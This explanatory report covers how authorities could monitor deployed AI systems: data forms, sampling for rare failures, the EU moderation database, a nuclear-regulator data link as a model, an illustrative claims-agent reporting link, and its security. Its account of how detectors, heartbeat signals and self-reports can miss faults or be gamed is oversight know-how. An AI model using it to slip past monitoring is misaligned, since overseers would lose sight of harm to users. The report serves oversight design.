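An authority could learn from a weekly count of complaints that something had gone wrong with the medicines chatbot, but not which answers were dangerous or why. To find that out, someone would have to read conversations in which people describe their illnesses. More detailed data usually costs more and intrudes further on privacy, so an authority needs to know which decisions the extra detail would help it make.

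### Four forms of data

The table compares the main forms of data for this chatbot, whose dangerous answers rose from 200 to 1,000 a day after an update.

| Form | What it would show | What it would miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate statistics, such as weekly complaints per 1,000 answers | Complaints rose after the update | Which answers were wrong, and errors that nobody complained about | Agreeing on definitions, after which the figures are cheap |
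| Incident reports | What happened to one patient, and perhaps why | Harm that nobody noticed or linked to the chatbot | Staff time to investigate each case |
| Event logs | The question, answer and model version behind each wrong dose | What the user did next | Storage, expert readers and loss of privacy |
| Live telemetry, such as answers blocked per minute | A sudden change, within minutes | The reasons for the change, and faults that affect no measurement | Equipment at both ends, and staff on duty at all hours |

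Live telemetry is worth collecting only if harm develops quickly and somebody can respond in time. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Acquisition of Reactor Data* (1980), which set out the four roles, called for data at a rate comparable to how fast a plant's critical systems change. At Three Mile Island and in other incidents, important readings had gone from acceptable to critical within seconds or minutes. The chatbot's errors build up over days, so a daily or weekly figure would be almost as useful as live data.

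Incident reports mean little without usage figures. Suppose one chatbot gives 200 million answers and causes 20 reported incidents, while another gives 10 million answers and causes five. The second has fewer reported incidents but five times the rate, 0.5 per million answers against 0.1. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) therefore calls for governments to link incident data with usage data.

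Some harm never produces an incident report. Rao and colleagues cite research on how reporting might capture harm that is spread over thousands of people and may not be visible in any one case, as with the bank model that refused too many older applicants.

### Who holds the data

Stein and colleagues distinguish the developer of a model, the host that runs the model on its servers, and the developer of the application that people use. OpenAI is all three for ChatGPT. Duolingo is the application developer for Duolingo Max, a language-learning application built on OpenAI's GPT-4, and receives the learners' usage data. The host also processes this data, but application developers and users often expect hosts to keep it private.

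Hosts can report total use by industry and region, and how many minutes each month a model was unavailable. The industry figures might show that most hospitals depend on one model, so that a single fault would affect them all. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority already monitors the availability of payment services in a similar way. Hosts may object that the industry figures would reveal gaps in the market to competitors.

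Application developers know more about what people are doing. Stein and colleagues suggest asking them what requests are intended for, such as therapy or screening job applications, and how much their applications use tools such as a web browser. Tool use helps to show how far a system can act on its own. They also suggest collecting anonymised conversations from users who agree to share them, although people who know they are sharing may not be typical. Finally, they suggest counting refused requests and closed accounts, which would indicate the scale of misuse. But a company that detects less misuse would report less of it, so collecting these counts could discourage companies from looking for misuse.

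The organization that needs evidence of harm often doesn't have it. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must monitor its performance, but the deployer may hold the necessary data. For example, the provider of the hospital triage model needs patients' final diagnoses to tell whether the model ranked sepsis patients too low, but the hospitals have those diagnoses. According to research that Rao and colleagues cite, privacy law may prevent a deployer from passing on logs that contain personal data. Gauci (2026), in *Monitoring AI Systems In Production*, warns that such gaps can also obscure who is accountable. It may be hard to hold anyone responsible for the triage model's errors if the provider never saw the diagnoses and the hospital never knew about the update.

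One solution is for deployers to do the counting. Each hospital could count the sepsis patients the model ranked too low, by model version, and send only those counts to the provider and the authority. No patient's record would leave the hospital. The authority would have to set one definition of "too low" for all hospitals, or the counts could not be compared.

Usage data is harder to collect for open-weight models, though how much harder depends on where they run. If a business runs one on servers rented from a cloud company, the cloud company still processes the usage data. If a hospital runs the model on its own machines, no outside company sees the data, but the hospital's regulator can ask the hospital for it. If individuals run a model at home, the authority has no practical source of usage data, but it can test the model itself and look for its effects elsewhere, such as in police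 reports of fraud.

### How the NRC shortened its list

Nuclear regulators were also tempted to collect everything. In 1980 a typical control room could receive about 1,000 analog signals, such as temperatures, and 1,500 digital ones, such as whether a valve was open. An NRC draft guide on monitoring accidents listed about 150 measurements for each of the two main types of reactor, and the NRC's staff proposed about 120 for the data link. The NRC's 2022 guidance requires only 23 for a boiling-water reactor and 30 for a pressurised-water reactor.

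Part of the reduction comes from how the NRC counts. One entry on the current list, such as the water levels in the steam generators, can stand for four separate readings. The list is also short because the NRC had limited its own role. In 1980 it expected that 120 measurements would let its staff judge whether a licensee's response was working and consider general courses of action. The staff would have needed far more measurements, including the positions of individual valves, to give detailed operating instructions.

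The guidance also explains how to choose between instruments that measure nearly the same thing. Licensees should look for the smallest set of readings that fully describes each item on the list. They should measure the flow of cooling water at the last point before it reaches its destination, since water that leaves a pump may not arrive. A pressure gauge that reads up to 100 pounds per square inch is better than a more precise one that stops at five, because the pressure during an accident may exceed five. Licensees should not average readings from separate cooling loops, because an average could hide a broken tube in one of them.

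These rules carry over well to AI. The authority should look at the answer the user received, after any safety filter has changed it, rather than the model's draft. It should ask for the number of complaints, not just whether there were more than 100. It should also get separate data for each language and customer group, because a chatbot that is safe in English may be dangerous in Polish.

A short list may leave out details that investigators need later. To address this, the NRC considered a system that would always hold the last 30 minutes of data from each plant. It would discard older data unless an accident began, in which case it would keep everything, including the readings from just before the accident. An AI company could similarly keep detailed logs for 30 days, then delete them unless a weekly figure had crossed a threshold. This would protect most users' privacy, but the company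 would lose the earliest evidence of any fault that took more than 30 days to notice.

### Finding rare failures

Suppose a service handles 10 million interactions a day, and one in 100,000 fails seriously, for example by recommending a fatal dose. That makes 100 serious failures a day. If the authority reads *n* records at random, the chance of finding no failure is (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ. To bring that chance down to 5%, it needs:

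n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 0.00001) ≈ 300,000

At five minutes per record, this would take more than 3,000 people a full day and give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Random sampling works much better for common faults. If a model gets one case in ten wrong, checking 29 records gives the same chance of seeing an error.

For rare failures, software has to search first. Imagine a detector that reads all 10 million records, catches 99% of the failures and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

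True alarms: 100 × 0.99 = 99

False alarms: 9,999,900 × 0.01 ≈ 100,000

Only about one alarm in 1,000 is real. The detector is quite accurate, but harmless interactions are so common that even a 1% error rate produces far more false alarms than real ones.

The number of alarms is therefore a poor measure to report to an authority. If failures doubled to 200 a day, total alarms would rise by about 100, from roughly 100,100 to 100,200. The total typically varies by about 300 from day to day by chance alone, so nobody would notice the increase.

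A second stage of review makes the figures usable. Suppose a slower, more careful check examines only the flagged records, and that it has the same error rates as the detector but makes its mistakes independently. It would pass on about 98 real failures and 1,000 false alarms, which a dozen people could read in a day. If failures doubled, this smaller total would rise by about three times its usual daily variation, enough to prompt questions. In practice the mistakes will not be fully independent. Two checks that use similar language models may wrongly flag the same harmless records, leaving people with far more to read.

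The company can do most of this work while the authority checks a sample. The authority would need about 3,000 randomly chosen alarms from the first stage to have a 95% chance of seeing a real failure, compared with 300,000 ordinary records. Knowing the intended use of each request also reduces the number of records needed. If half of the failures occur among the 2% of interactions that concern medicines, the failure rate there is one in 4,000, and 12,000 randomly chosen records of those interactions would give the same 95% chance.

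The authority cannot learn what the detector missed by reading its alarms. In this example the detector misses about one failure a day, and the authority would have to read around 30 million unflagged records for a 95% chance of finding one. Planting known failures among the records is much easier. If the authority plants 300 and the detector catches them all, the authority can be 95% confident that the detector catches at least 99% of failures of that kind (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The detector may still miss kinds of failure that nobody thought to plant, so it is also worth reading a few hundred randomly chosen unflagged records, which would be enough to catch a common one.

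These calculations depend on reviewers recognising failures, which is easier in some fields than in others. A pharmacist can check a dose in a reference book, but two reviewers may disagree about whether a chatbot gave bad advice on leaving a marriage. An authority will get more reliable figures if it starts with failures that experts can agree on.

### The EU's database of moderation decisions

Under the Digital Services Act, online platforms must give a "statement of reasons" for each decision to remove or restrict a user's content. Since September 2023 they have submitted these statements to a public database, partly through an API. By September 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* counted 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over 180 days, or about 21 million a day.

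In *The DSA Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023) examined all 353 million records that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days, and compared them with the transparency reports that the platforms have to publish. They found that a "remarkable fraction" of the data was inconsistent, and that X, formerly Twitter, had the worst inconsistencies. According to *Trading nuance for scale*, X reported to the database that it moderated content only by hand, but acknowledged using automated tools in its transparency reports.

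The contradiction was discovered because X had to describe the same activity in two places. An AI authority could likewise request a few important figures through two routes, for example by asking both the application developer and the businesses that use the application for the number of complaints. A mismatch could also come from carelessness or different definitions, so it would not prove that anybody had lied.

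The database was also partly to blame. Trujillo and colleagues found that its structure did not fully suit what platforms needed to report. Three years after it opened, the most frequently reported violation was still "other violation of provider's terms and conditions", from which a reader learns very little. An authority that designs a form for AI failures should test it on a few hundred real cases and add categories until few cases fall under "other".

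Pooled figures can mislead even when every record is correct. Trujillo and colleagues criticise an earlier study in which TikTok supplied more than 60% of the records, so the results mostly reflected one platform. An average error rate for all chatbots would likewise mostly reflect one chatbot if it gave most of the answers.

Still, the database has revealed patterns that individual complaints could not. *Trading nuance for scale* used 439 million statements to show that eight very large platforms made the vast majority of their decisions automatically and applied them uniformly across Europe. Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024) studied 131 million statements and, as Trujillo and colleagues report, concluded that self-reported data needs other sources and firm enforcement alongside it. That seems right for AI too. Self-reported figures are good for deciding where to look, but an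 authority should check them before using them to punish or clear a company.

### Summaries that protect privacy

Companies can also describe how people use AI without handing over conversations. Clio, a tool Anthropic introduced in 2024, uses a language model to summarise each conversation without personal details. It then groups similar summaries and leaves out groups that are too small. An authority might receive a monthly list of these groups, with entries such as "doses of painkillers for children, 40,000 conversations".

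Such a list would show what people use a chatbot for, which could help check a maker's claim that nobody relies on it for medical advice. It would be much less useful for finding rare failures. If the tool left out every group of fewer than 1,000 conversations, 100 fatal-dose answers would either be missing from the list or be included in a larger group that looks harmless. Rao and colleagues quote Clio's developers on this trade-off between privacy and detail. The developers also caution that the tool cannot establish what users intended and that its findings may not apply to other AI systems.

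Removing names from conversations protects users less than it seems to. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that times and details in an incident report could help an outsider identify a user. In another study, software for detecting personal information mostly missed the sensitive content of sexual stories that people wrote with a chatbot.

The authority could also query data that stays on the company's servers. Stein and Dunlop mention software that lets researchers analyse such data without seeing it. The authority could, for example, ask how many users received a certain warning and get back only a number. Even then, the company has to limit the questions, because several counts together can reveal what one person did. If 12 people in a village asked about HIV drugs and 11 of them were under 80, those two counts reveal that the village's only resident aged 80 or over asked about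 them.

Stein and Dunlop also mention arguments for monitoring only businesses that use autonomous AI agents or work in high-risk industries. This would leave most private conversations unmonitored. But it would also miss the medicines chatbot if its maker sold it as a general assistant. An authority that limits its monitoring this way should therefore still collect aggregate figures on consumer products.

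### A first list for the chatbot

Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories, which an authority can use to check its list of data to collect for gaps. The table applies these categories to the chatbot. Each weekly figure would include the model version.

| Category | Weekly figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality: does it still work as intended? | Dangerous doses in 2,000 randomly chosen answers about medicines | Company, with pharmacists as reviewers |
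| Operations: is the service reliable? | Number of answers and minutes of downtime | Host |
| Human factors: how do people and the system interact? | Complaints per 1,000 answers | Company |
| Security: can people attack or misuse it? | Confirmed cases of users getting around the safety filter | Company |
| Compliance: does it follow the rules? | Share of the sampled answers that lack a required warning | Company, with the same reviewers |
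| Large-scale impacts: what does it do to society? | Poisonings in which the patient had followed a chatbot's advice | Poison centres |

A few pharmacists could read the sample of 2,000 answers. They would expect to find about two dangerous doses in a sample from before the update and about ten in one from after it. The figure from the poison centres matters because it does not depend on the company, but it would probably come too late to serve as a warning, and it would miss patients who never mentioned the chatbot.

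Rao and colleagues report that workshop participants wanted a baseline for each system and a threshold at which a deviation leads to a review. The authority could collect figures for two or three months before setting these thresholds. The participants also raised Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working once people are under pressure to improve it. The authority would have to watch for this, because a company could, for example, reduce complaints by making the complaint button harder to find instead of fixing its chatbot.

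Stein and colleagues expect governments to learn which data they need by requesting some, analysing it and judging whether it was useful. That includes dropping figures that aren't useful. For example, if nobody at the authority has used the downtime figure after a year, the host should be able to stop sending it.

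## Building the connection, step by step

Once an authority has listed the data it wants, engineers on both sides have to agree on how to send the data, how often, and what to do when the connection breaks. The Emergency Response Data System (ERDS), which links the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to US reactors, is a useful model because NUREG-1394, the NRC's published guidance, describes how the system works down to single characters. The NRC set up ERDS in 1991 and 1992 and moved it to ordinary commercial servers and the internet in 2007.

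### How a plant connects

US rules sort nuclear emergencies into four classes, of which an "alert" is the second lowest. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix E to Part 50* gives operators 15 minutes to declare an emergency after their instruments show that the plant has crossed a set threshold. After declaring an alert or anything worse, the plant must switch on the link as soon as possible and within an hour. The NRC could therefore wait up to 75 minutes for its first data, relying on the telephone until then.

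The data travels over the internet through a virtual private network, an encrypted tunnel between two networks. The NRC supplies the device at the plant's end of the tunnel and maintains everything from there on. The plant provides the computer and software that collect the readings. Its computer and the NRC's then exchange short text messages in a fixed order:

1. The plant's computer sends a three-character code for the reactor, the word LINK, and the local date and time.
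2. The NRC's computer answers with the same code and the word ACCEPTED or DENIED.
3. At least two seconds after accepting, the NRC's computer sends the word INITIATE.
4. The plant's computer sends a packet of readings every 15 seconds.
5. Either computer ends the transmission with the word TERMINATE.

The NRC's computer normally answers automatically, but staff can switch it to manual and decide whether to accept a plant's connection. Each reactor has its own data stream, even when several share a site.

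### What a packet contains

A packet begins with the reactor's code, the date and the time. The readings follow, each with a point name of up to 12 characters, a value of up to 20 characters and a quality tag. In one example from the guidance, the point B21CP004 has the value −0.1234 and the tag 3, which means the value is bad. A tag of 0 means good, 2 means suspect, and 5 means an operator typed the value in. The tags matter because a broken gauge can produce a plausible number. Without them, the NRC's experts might spend an hour investigating a fall in pressure that the plant's staff already know is false.

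The packet ends with a checksum, which the plant's computer calculates by adding up the numerical codes of the characters. If the NRC's computer gets a different sum, something changed on the way. This method misses some errors, such as 12 arriving as 21, which leaves the sum the same. It also doesn't protect against tampering, since anyone who alters a reading can recalculate the sum.

The packets can be short because the NRC keeps the meaning of each point in a separate database, the Data Point Library. An entry gives the units, the range of the instrument, the alarm levels and anything else an outsider would need to read the value as the plant's own staff do. One sample entry describes the water level in a storage tank as a percentage. A reading of 0% sounds like an empty tank, but 245,000 gallons remain below the zero point. Each percentage point above it stands for another 1,692 gallons,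 so the tank's total capacity is:

245,000 + 100 × 1,692 = 414,200 gallons

An expert at headquarters who did not know this might recommend emergency measures for a tank that was more than half full.

### Failures, tests and changes

If the plant's computer gets no answer or receives DENIED, it repeats the request every minute. After five minutes without a response, the plant's staff notify the NRC. If the connection breaks during an emergency, the plant's computer sends RECONNECT instead of LINK, and the NRC's computer answers with ACCEPTED and INITIATE as before.

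The NRC also has a backup data centre with a synchronised copy of the data. If headquarters is unavailable, the tunnel devices switch to the backup automatically. Technicians switch them back by hand once headquarters is stable, presumably to keep the connection from alternating between sites during a fault.

The NRC tests the link with every operating plant once a quarter. Plants that can produce simulated data for drills send it to a separate server, so nobody mistakes a drill for an accident. The telephone line still carries information that instruments do not record, such as what the operators are doing and whether they think people nearby should leave.

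Plants must give at least 30 days' notice before they change hardware or software in a way that could affect the message format. When they change the data points themselves, they have 30 days afterwards to report it. Under the second rule, a plant could move the zero point of its tank gauge, and the NRC could misread the level for a month. An AI authority would do better to require notice of new definitions before they take effect.

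### Why the NRC cannot open the link

The NRC's equipment cannot start a connection to a plant. The guidance gives no reason for this, but the restriction suits an agency whose main role is to monitor. It also improves security, because someone who broke into the NRC's servers could not use them to open a connection to a reactor site. But the plant decides when the NRC begins to receive data, so the NRC depends on the one-hour rule.

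ERDS carries some messages to the plant, so it is not strictly a one-way link. These are the words ACCEPTED and INITIATE, and messages that suspend and resume the transmission. A data diode would block them. They concern only the transmission, and none can operate a pump or a valve.

The system that feeds the link may share equipment with a reactor's safety systems, such as those that shut the reactor down automatically. Where the two could communicate, the plant must install isolation devices between them. Otherwise, an electrical fault or a flood of messages on the link's side might stop a safety system from working when needed. The NRC's advisory committee raised a similar worry about reliability in 1980.

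The NRC reduced this risk, and the cost, by using only data that plants already had on their computers. The NRC's *Emergency Response Data System (Generic Letter 89-15)* (1989) invited more plants to join before the link became compulsory. It put the cost at $20,000 to $50,000 per reactor where no new hardware was necessary. Two sites needed extra computer equipment at about $150,000. About 10 to 15% of the plants' systems had hardware limits, such as no free port for the connection, and the NRC was willing to wait until those plants upgraded.

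The same letter reports that in trials with three plants, the NRC's response teams worked faster and made better predictions. The teams also stopped asking the plants for individual readings and asked instead about the overall situation and the planned response. The NRC was assessing its own project in a letter meant to recruit volunteers, but it is plausible that people who can see the readings spend less time asking for them.

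The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a rule proposed in July 2026, would let any reactor choose performance-based emergency planning instead of Appendix E, which contains the duty to run the link. A plant that switched might no longer have to keep the link unless its licence or another rule required it.

### Push, pull or query

In a push link like ERDS, the authority needs no access to the company's network and can easily notice a missing delivery, but the company controls what it sends and when. In a pull link, the authority chooses when to collect the data, which makes it harder for a company to tidy up its data beforehand. The company also has less work to do. But the authority must hold working access keys to the systems of every company it supervises, and a thief who stole those keys could enter all of them.

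The authority can also query data that stays on the company's servers, for example by having an insurer run a program that counts refusals by district. It could then ask a new question whenever it suspected a problem. However, it would rely on the insurer to run the program on complete data, and the insurer would learn from each question what the authority suspects.

For most AI systems, it makes sense for the company to push a small set of data regularly and for the authority to use queries to follow up on anything odd.

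### Continuous or triggered

ERDS began as a triggered link, and the rules still require transmission only from an alert onwards. A triggered link collects less data, costs less to staff, and gives officials fewer opportunities to interfere in normal operation. But it starts late, and plants do not have to send readings from before the activation, so the NRC may miss the minutes in which the accident began. The NRC now encourages plants to transmit around the clock, so that nobody has to remember to switch the link on.

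A link that is normally off can also break without anyone noticing. If a cable fails the day after a quarterly test, the fault could go undetected until the next emergency or the next test, about three months later. With a continuous link, both sides would notice within minutes.

The case for continuous transmission is stronger for AI than for reactors. Operators usually know when a reactor is in trouble, and they follow written thresholds for declaring an emergency. An insurer whose AI agent refuses valid claims may not know that anything is wrong, so it would never start sending data. An authority could therefore receive basic records continuously, and full case files only after those records or a complaint gave it a reason to request them.

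### Direct or through an intermediary

ERDS lets plants connect directly, or lets a company with several reactors send all their data through a central data centre. The NRC also acts as an intermediary for the states around a plant, which can view the data on the NRC's website. State and federal officials therefore look at the same numbers when they decide whether to evacuate people.

Intermediaries are more attractive in AI because there are so many deployers. If 1,000 clinics use software from one vendor, the vendor could collect their records and send them on, and the authority would maintain one connection instead of 1,000. But a single failure would cut off the records from all 1,000 clinics, and the vendor could hold back records that make its product look bad. Large deployers can probably manage a direct link. For small ones, the authority could accept the vendor as intermediary and,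 each month, ask a few clinics for their own copies of the records and compare them with what the vendor sent.

### One-way or two-way

A strict one-way link protects best against intruders, but the sender never learns whether a packet arrived. The sender can number its packets so that the authority notices when one is missing, but someone then has to request it through another channel. If the link can carry receipts back, the sender's computer can resend lost packets automatically.

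The choice depends mostly on what an intruder could do. A strict one-way link is worth the trouble for an AI system that helps run a power grid, but a link that returns only receipts seems safe enough for one that handles small insurance claims. Whether commands should ever travel back depends more on the authority's powers than on the equipment.

### What existing telemetry standards cover

Companies that run AI agents already record what the agents do to find faults and track costs. Many of their tools build on OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. It represents the handling of a request as a trace, which is made up of timed steps called spans. Under its conventions for generative AI, each agent run, model call and tool call becomes a span, as *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) explains. The conventions also include standard field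 names for the model's provider, the model requested, the model that answered, and the amount of text processed.

This is a good starting point for an authority, because companies could reuse software they already have, much as nuclear plants did. The conventions now cover whole workflows and the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to outside tools, but *The Two-Ledger Model* (2026) gives their overall status as "Development". Names and fields may still change, so a regulation should refer to a dated version or leave the details to guidance that the authority can update.

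A request is harder to follow when several agents handle it. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* describes a system of five agents that each write their own log, so engineers have to join the logs of every agent a request reached to follow it. This would be much easier if the agents passed a shared trace identifier to each other. Allianz's Nemo has seven agents, so without such an identifier, an authority might receive seven sets of records for one spoiled-food claim and be unable to match them.

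Even a complete set of standard fields may not explain a failure. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) points out that standards set how evidence is captured but do not determine whether it contains the connections needed for a diagnosis. The benchmark removes one kind of information at a time, such as which agent acted or how the run ended, and measures which questions about the failure investigators can still answer. An authority could run a similar test on its own format before making it compulsory. It could give its staff only the records the link would carry for 20 past failures with known causes, and count how many causes they find.

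Another gap in the data is the agent's reasoning. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) notes that OpenTelemetry's conventions were not designed to capture reasoning, and argues that nobody can reliably reconstruct it afterwards from a system's saved state. It therefore proposes recording the reasoning as the agent works. That would help investigators, though the reasons a model writes down do not always match what produced its answer.

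Two companies have proposed formats meant for accountability. In *Agentic process evidence* (2026), Kainan and Hershman of the software company JFrog describe a signed record of how AI agents produced a piece of software. They write that no widely adopted standard yet makes it possible to trace and govern what agents do. Each record must name an accountable owner and the result. Naming the model and the human reviewer is optional, but an authority would want both to be compulsory. Kainan and Hershman also stress that a signature shows who produced a record and that nobody has changed it since, but cannot show that the record is complete or true.

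The second proposal, *Traccia* (Naik, Saroj and colleagues, 2026), turns OpenTelemetry traces into packages of evidence for particular articles of the EU's AI Act, including those on logging and human oversight. Naik and colleagues argue that raw telemetry lacks the structure and verification that compliance requires. Traccia is their company's product, and it is still unclear whether regulators would accept its packages.

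There does not yet seem to be a common format for sending such records to a supervising authority, an agreed definition of what counts as human approval, a standard tag for how reliable a record is, or a rule for what it means when records stop arriving.

### An illustrative link for a claims agent

The following design fills those gaps for one invented case. It is only an illustration, and all its figures are assumptions.

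Suppose an insurer uses an AI agent to handle 5,000 small household claims a day. The agent pays claims below 200 dollars on its own. It passes larger claims, and any claim it would refuse, to an employee. The authority monitors the agent and can order the insurer to suspend it.

The insurer's software copies a record of each event into a separate queue. Every five minutes, a sending program connects to the authority and transmits the new records, and the authority returns the number of the last record it received. The agent never waits for the connection, and nothing can write to the agent through it. This separation serves the same purpose as the isolation devices in a nuclear plant.

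The insurer keeps each record at least until the receipt arrives. ERDS doesn't need to do this because its packets describe the current state of the reactor. If one is lost, the next gives the pressure 15 seconds later. But each claim record describes a different event, so later records can't replace a lost one.

The table shows a record of one step, in which the agent checks whether a storm caused the power cut.

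| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Record number | 48213 | A gap in the numbers reveals a lost record |
| Time | 4 March 2027, 14:05:09, universal time | Puts events in order without converting time zones |
| Claim code | A random code in place of the policy number | Connects all the steps of one claim |
| District | Northern hills, 9,000 households | Reveals local faults |
| System version | 7.2 | Identifies the insurer's instructions, tools and settings |
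| Model version | Requested: newest; used: release of 1 March | Reveals an update by the model's supplier |
| Event type | Tool call | Separates tool calls from model calls, human decisions and payments |
| Tool called | Weather lookup | Helps to locate the source of an error |
| Human approval | Not needed for this step | Shows who made the decision |
| Outcome | No storm found | Shows what the step produced |
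| Quality tag | 0 (complete) | Warns of missing, doubtful or invented data |

The distinction between the model requested and the model used comes from Kainan and Hershman's format. It is useful because a deployer that always requests a supplier's newest model may not notice when the supplier replaces that model.

The quality tags could follow the NRC's, with values for missing, suspect, wrong and manually entered data. If the insurer later learns that the weather service was down that afternoon, it sends a correction marking the record as wrong. The original stays in the authority's database so investigators can see what information the agent had at the time.

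The customer's messages and the agent's replies stay with the insurer. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) suggests that audit records of tool calls could contain hashes in place of the raw content. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and it changes if the text changes. If the authority later asks for the full file on a claim, it can recalculate the hash to check that the insurer has not altered the file since. Short answers need extra protection, because an outsider could hash a few likely words, such as "refused", and see which one matches. The insurer can prevent this by adding random characters to the answer before hashing it.

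The design also needs its own version of the Data Point Library. "Approved by staff" could mean that an employee read the file, or that someone approved 200 claims with one click. The library would define the term, and the record of each human decision would include how long the file was open. The insurer would have to announce a new definition 30 days ahead. It would not have to do this for every model update, because that would delay urgent repairs and every record already shows the model version.

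These records can reveal faults that would not show up in weekly totals. Suppose that after the release of 1 March, the agent confuses the northern hills with another place of the same name and looks up the wrong weather. A storm hits, 60 households there claim for spoiled food, and staff approve 50 wrong refusals in under a minute each. The insurer handles 35,000 claims that week, so 50 extra refusals raise the refusal rate by only 0.14 percentage points. But the authority's software could within hours find 50 refusals from one district, all with the result "no storm found" and from the same model release, while households in neighbouring districts were paid.

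### How much data this produces

If each claim creates 12 records of 600 bytes, the insurer sends:

5,000 × 12 × 600 bytes = 36 megabytes a day

A reactor that sends 60 readings of 23 characters every 15 seconds produces about 8 megabytes a day, so the two links carry similar amounts of data. After a big storm the insurer might send ten times as much, which an ordinary internet connection can still carry easily. If every record also included the full text, at 20 kilobytes each, the daily volume would be about 1.2 gigabytes.

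An authority with 200 such insurers would receive about 7 gigabytes a day, or 2.6 terabytes a year, excluding the text. That fits on a single hard disk. Reading the data is much harder than storing it. There are 12 million records a day, so software has to search them first.

### A rule for silence

When no records arrive, there may be no claims, the agent may be switched off, or the link may have failed. The authority must be able to tell these apart, so the sending program transmits a "still running" packet every five minutes, even when it has no records to send. The packet includes the agent's status (working, stopped or under maintenance) and the number of records waiting in the queue.

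The authority also has to decide how many missing packets should raise an alarm. Suppose 1% of packets fail to arrive on time, independently of each other. Each insurer sends 288 packets a day, so with 200 insurers the authority can expect this many false alarms:

Alarm after two missing packets: 0.01² × 288 × 200 ≈ 5.8 a day

Alarm after three missing packets: 0.01³ × 288 × 200 ≈ 0.06 a day, or one every 17 days

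Waiting five minutes longer removes almost all the false alarms. In practice, failures cluster because a network fault that delays one packet often delays the next, so the authority would adjust the threshold after a few months of experience.

After three missing packets, or 15 minutes, both computers would alert the staff on duty. If the link was still down after an hour, the insurer would have to report by telephone whether the agent was working and what had gone wrong. After 24 hours, employees would have to approve every payment until the link was working again and the missing records had arrived. This ensures that an insurer gains nothing by unplugging the link. The approval requirement starts only after 24 hours because a storm that cuts network cables also leaves thousands of households waiting for money.

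A regular signal proves only that the sending program works. If the software that writes the records crashed, the agent could keep paying claims while the authority received empty packets on time all day. To catch this, the insurer could run one invented claim through the whole system every hour. Its records, tagged as a test, should reach the authority within one or two packets. If they don't, the alarm procedure starts, just as it would if the link went silent.

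## Securing the connection and checking that the data is true

A link like the one from the insurer's claims agent can go wrong in four ways. An intruder could use it to get into the insurer's systems, or could steal the authority's stored records. The insurer could send false or selective records. The link could also fail when the authority needs it. Protecting against one of these dangers can make another worse. For example, if the authority deletes its records every night, thieves have little to steal, but the authority cannot check last month's figures for signs of tampering.

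### What happened to wiretap interfaces

Phone networks are useful evidence about intruders because they have functions built for outsiders, such as the police. With a court's permission, the phone company can copy a suspect's calls to a police line.

In Greece, someone used these functions in Vodafone's network to tap about 100 phones from around the time of the 2004 Athens Olympics. The targets included the prime minister, several ministers, the mayor of Athens, activists and an employee of the US embassy. According to *The Athens Affair*, by Prevelakis and Spinellis, the equipment's maker, Ericsson, discovered the taps by accident in early 2005 while investigating why text messages had failed to arrive. The Greek communications privacy authority fined Vodafone €76 million in December 2006. When Prevelakis and Spinellis wrote in 2007, nobody had established who was responsible or how many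 calls the intruders had recorded.

Vodafone had not ordered the wiretap functions. They came with a software upgrade in early 2003, without the optional program that manages police requests. A network that has both the functions and the program can compare the taps that are running with the taps that police have requested, and so find any that nobody requested. Vodafone could not do this because it had no list of requests.

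Much of the evidence was then lost. One important log went back only five days because billing data took up the space. During the investigation, Vodafone wiped the access logs of two servers in an upgrade and destroyed visitors' books whose six-month retention period had ended. It had also disabled the intruders' software at once, which almost certainly warned them. Prevelakis and Spinellis recommend keeping all data after a break-in, comparing call records with billing records, and monitoring the network from a separate computer with its own software. They also say that scapegoating the phone company encourages others to hide break-ins.

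The American case was larger. In November 2024, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) announced that hackers affiliated with China had broken into several telecommunications companies. The hackers stole customers' call records and accessed the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. They also copied information that was subject to court-ordered law enforcement requests. Nextgov/FCW's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025) reports that the group, which investigators call Salt Typhoon, reached at least nine US providers and dozens abroad. At several US firms, it breached the systems that hold wiretap requests. According to Axios' *Telcos struggle to boot Chinese hackers from networks* (2024), officials believed that most people whose call records the hackers collected were in the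 Washington area, but would not estimate their number.

The security researcher Matt Blaze concludes from the Greek affair that built-in interception interfaces "become inviting targets for abuse". The American findings support this, although they do not show that the hackers first got in through the wiretap systems.

Authorities' own systems are targets too. In February 2026, the FBI began investigating a breach of a system that stores surveillance data. Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers* (2026) notes that such data could help foreign hackers work out whom the United States is spying on. The breach counted as a "major incident" under federal standards, and Bloomberg's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026) reports that the system also held personal information about people under investigation.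 In November, President Trump acknowledged a hack of an FBI crime database that police nationwide use to track wanted and missing people. The extent of the hack was still unclear when DiMolfetta reported on it in *Trump acknowledges FBI crime database hack as scope remains unclear* (2026).

Nobody can undo such a theft. An FBI official quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *FBI is probing ‘suspicious’ breach into bureau networks* (2026) expected Salt Typhoon to keep what it had stolen "in perpetuity".

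### How far a one-way link avoids these problems

Supporters of a data link could reply that a narrow one-way link is much safer than a wiretap interface, which accepts commands and lets its user choose a customer and listen to everything the customer says. The insurer's link sends a fixed set of fields about each claim and leaves customers' messages with the insurer. If the link were strictly one-way, an intruder at the authority could not use it to pick out a household, read its messages or change a payment.

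This reply is largely right about break-ins that start at the authority, and reactor operators isolate safety systems from the NRC's link for the same reason. But the Greek intruders changed software inside the phone company, possibly with an insider's help, so blocking messages from outside might not have stopped them. Someone with similar access at the insurer could make the sending program transmit more than it should. The insurer could guard against this by running a separate filter that blocks any record with an unlisted field or destination.

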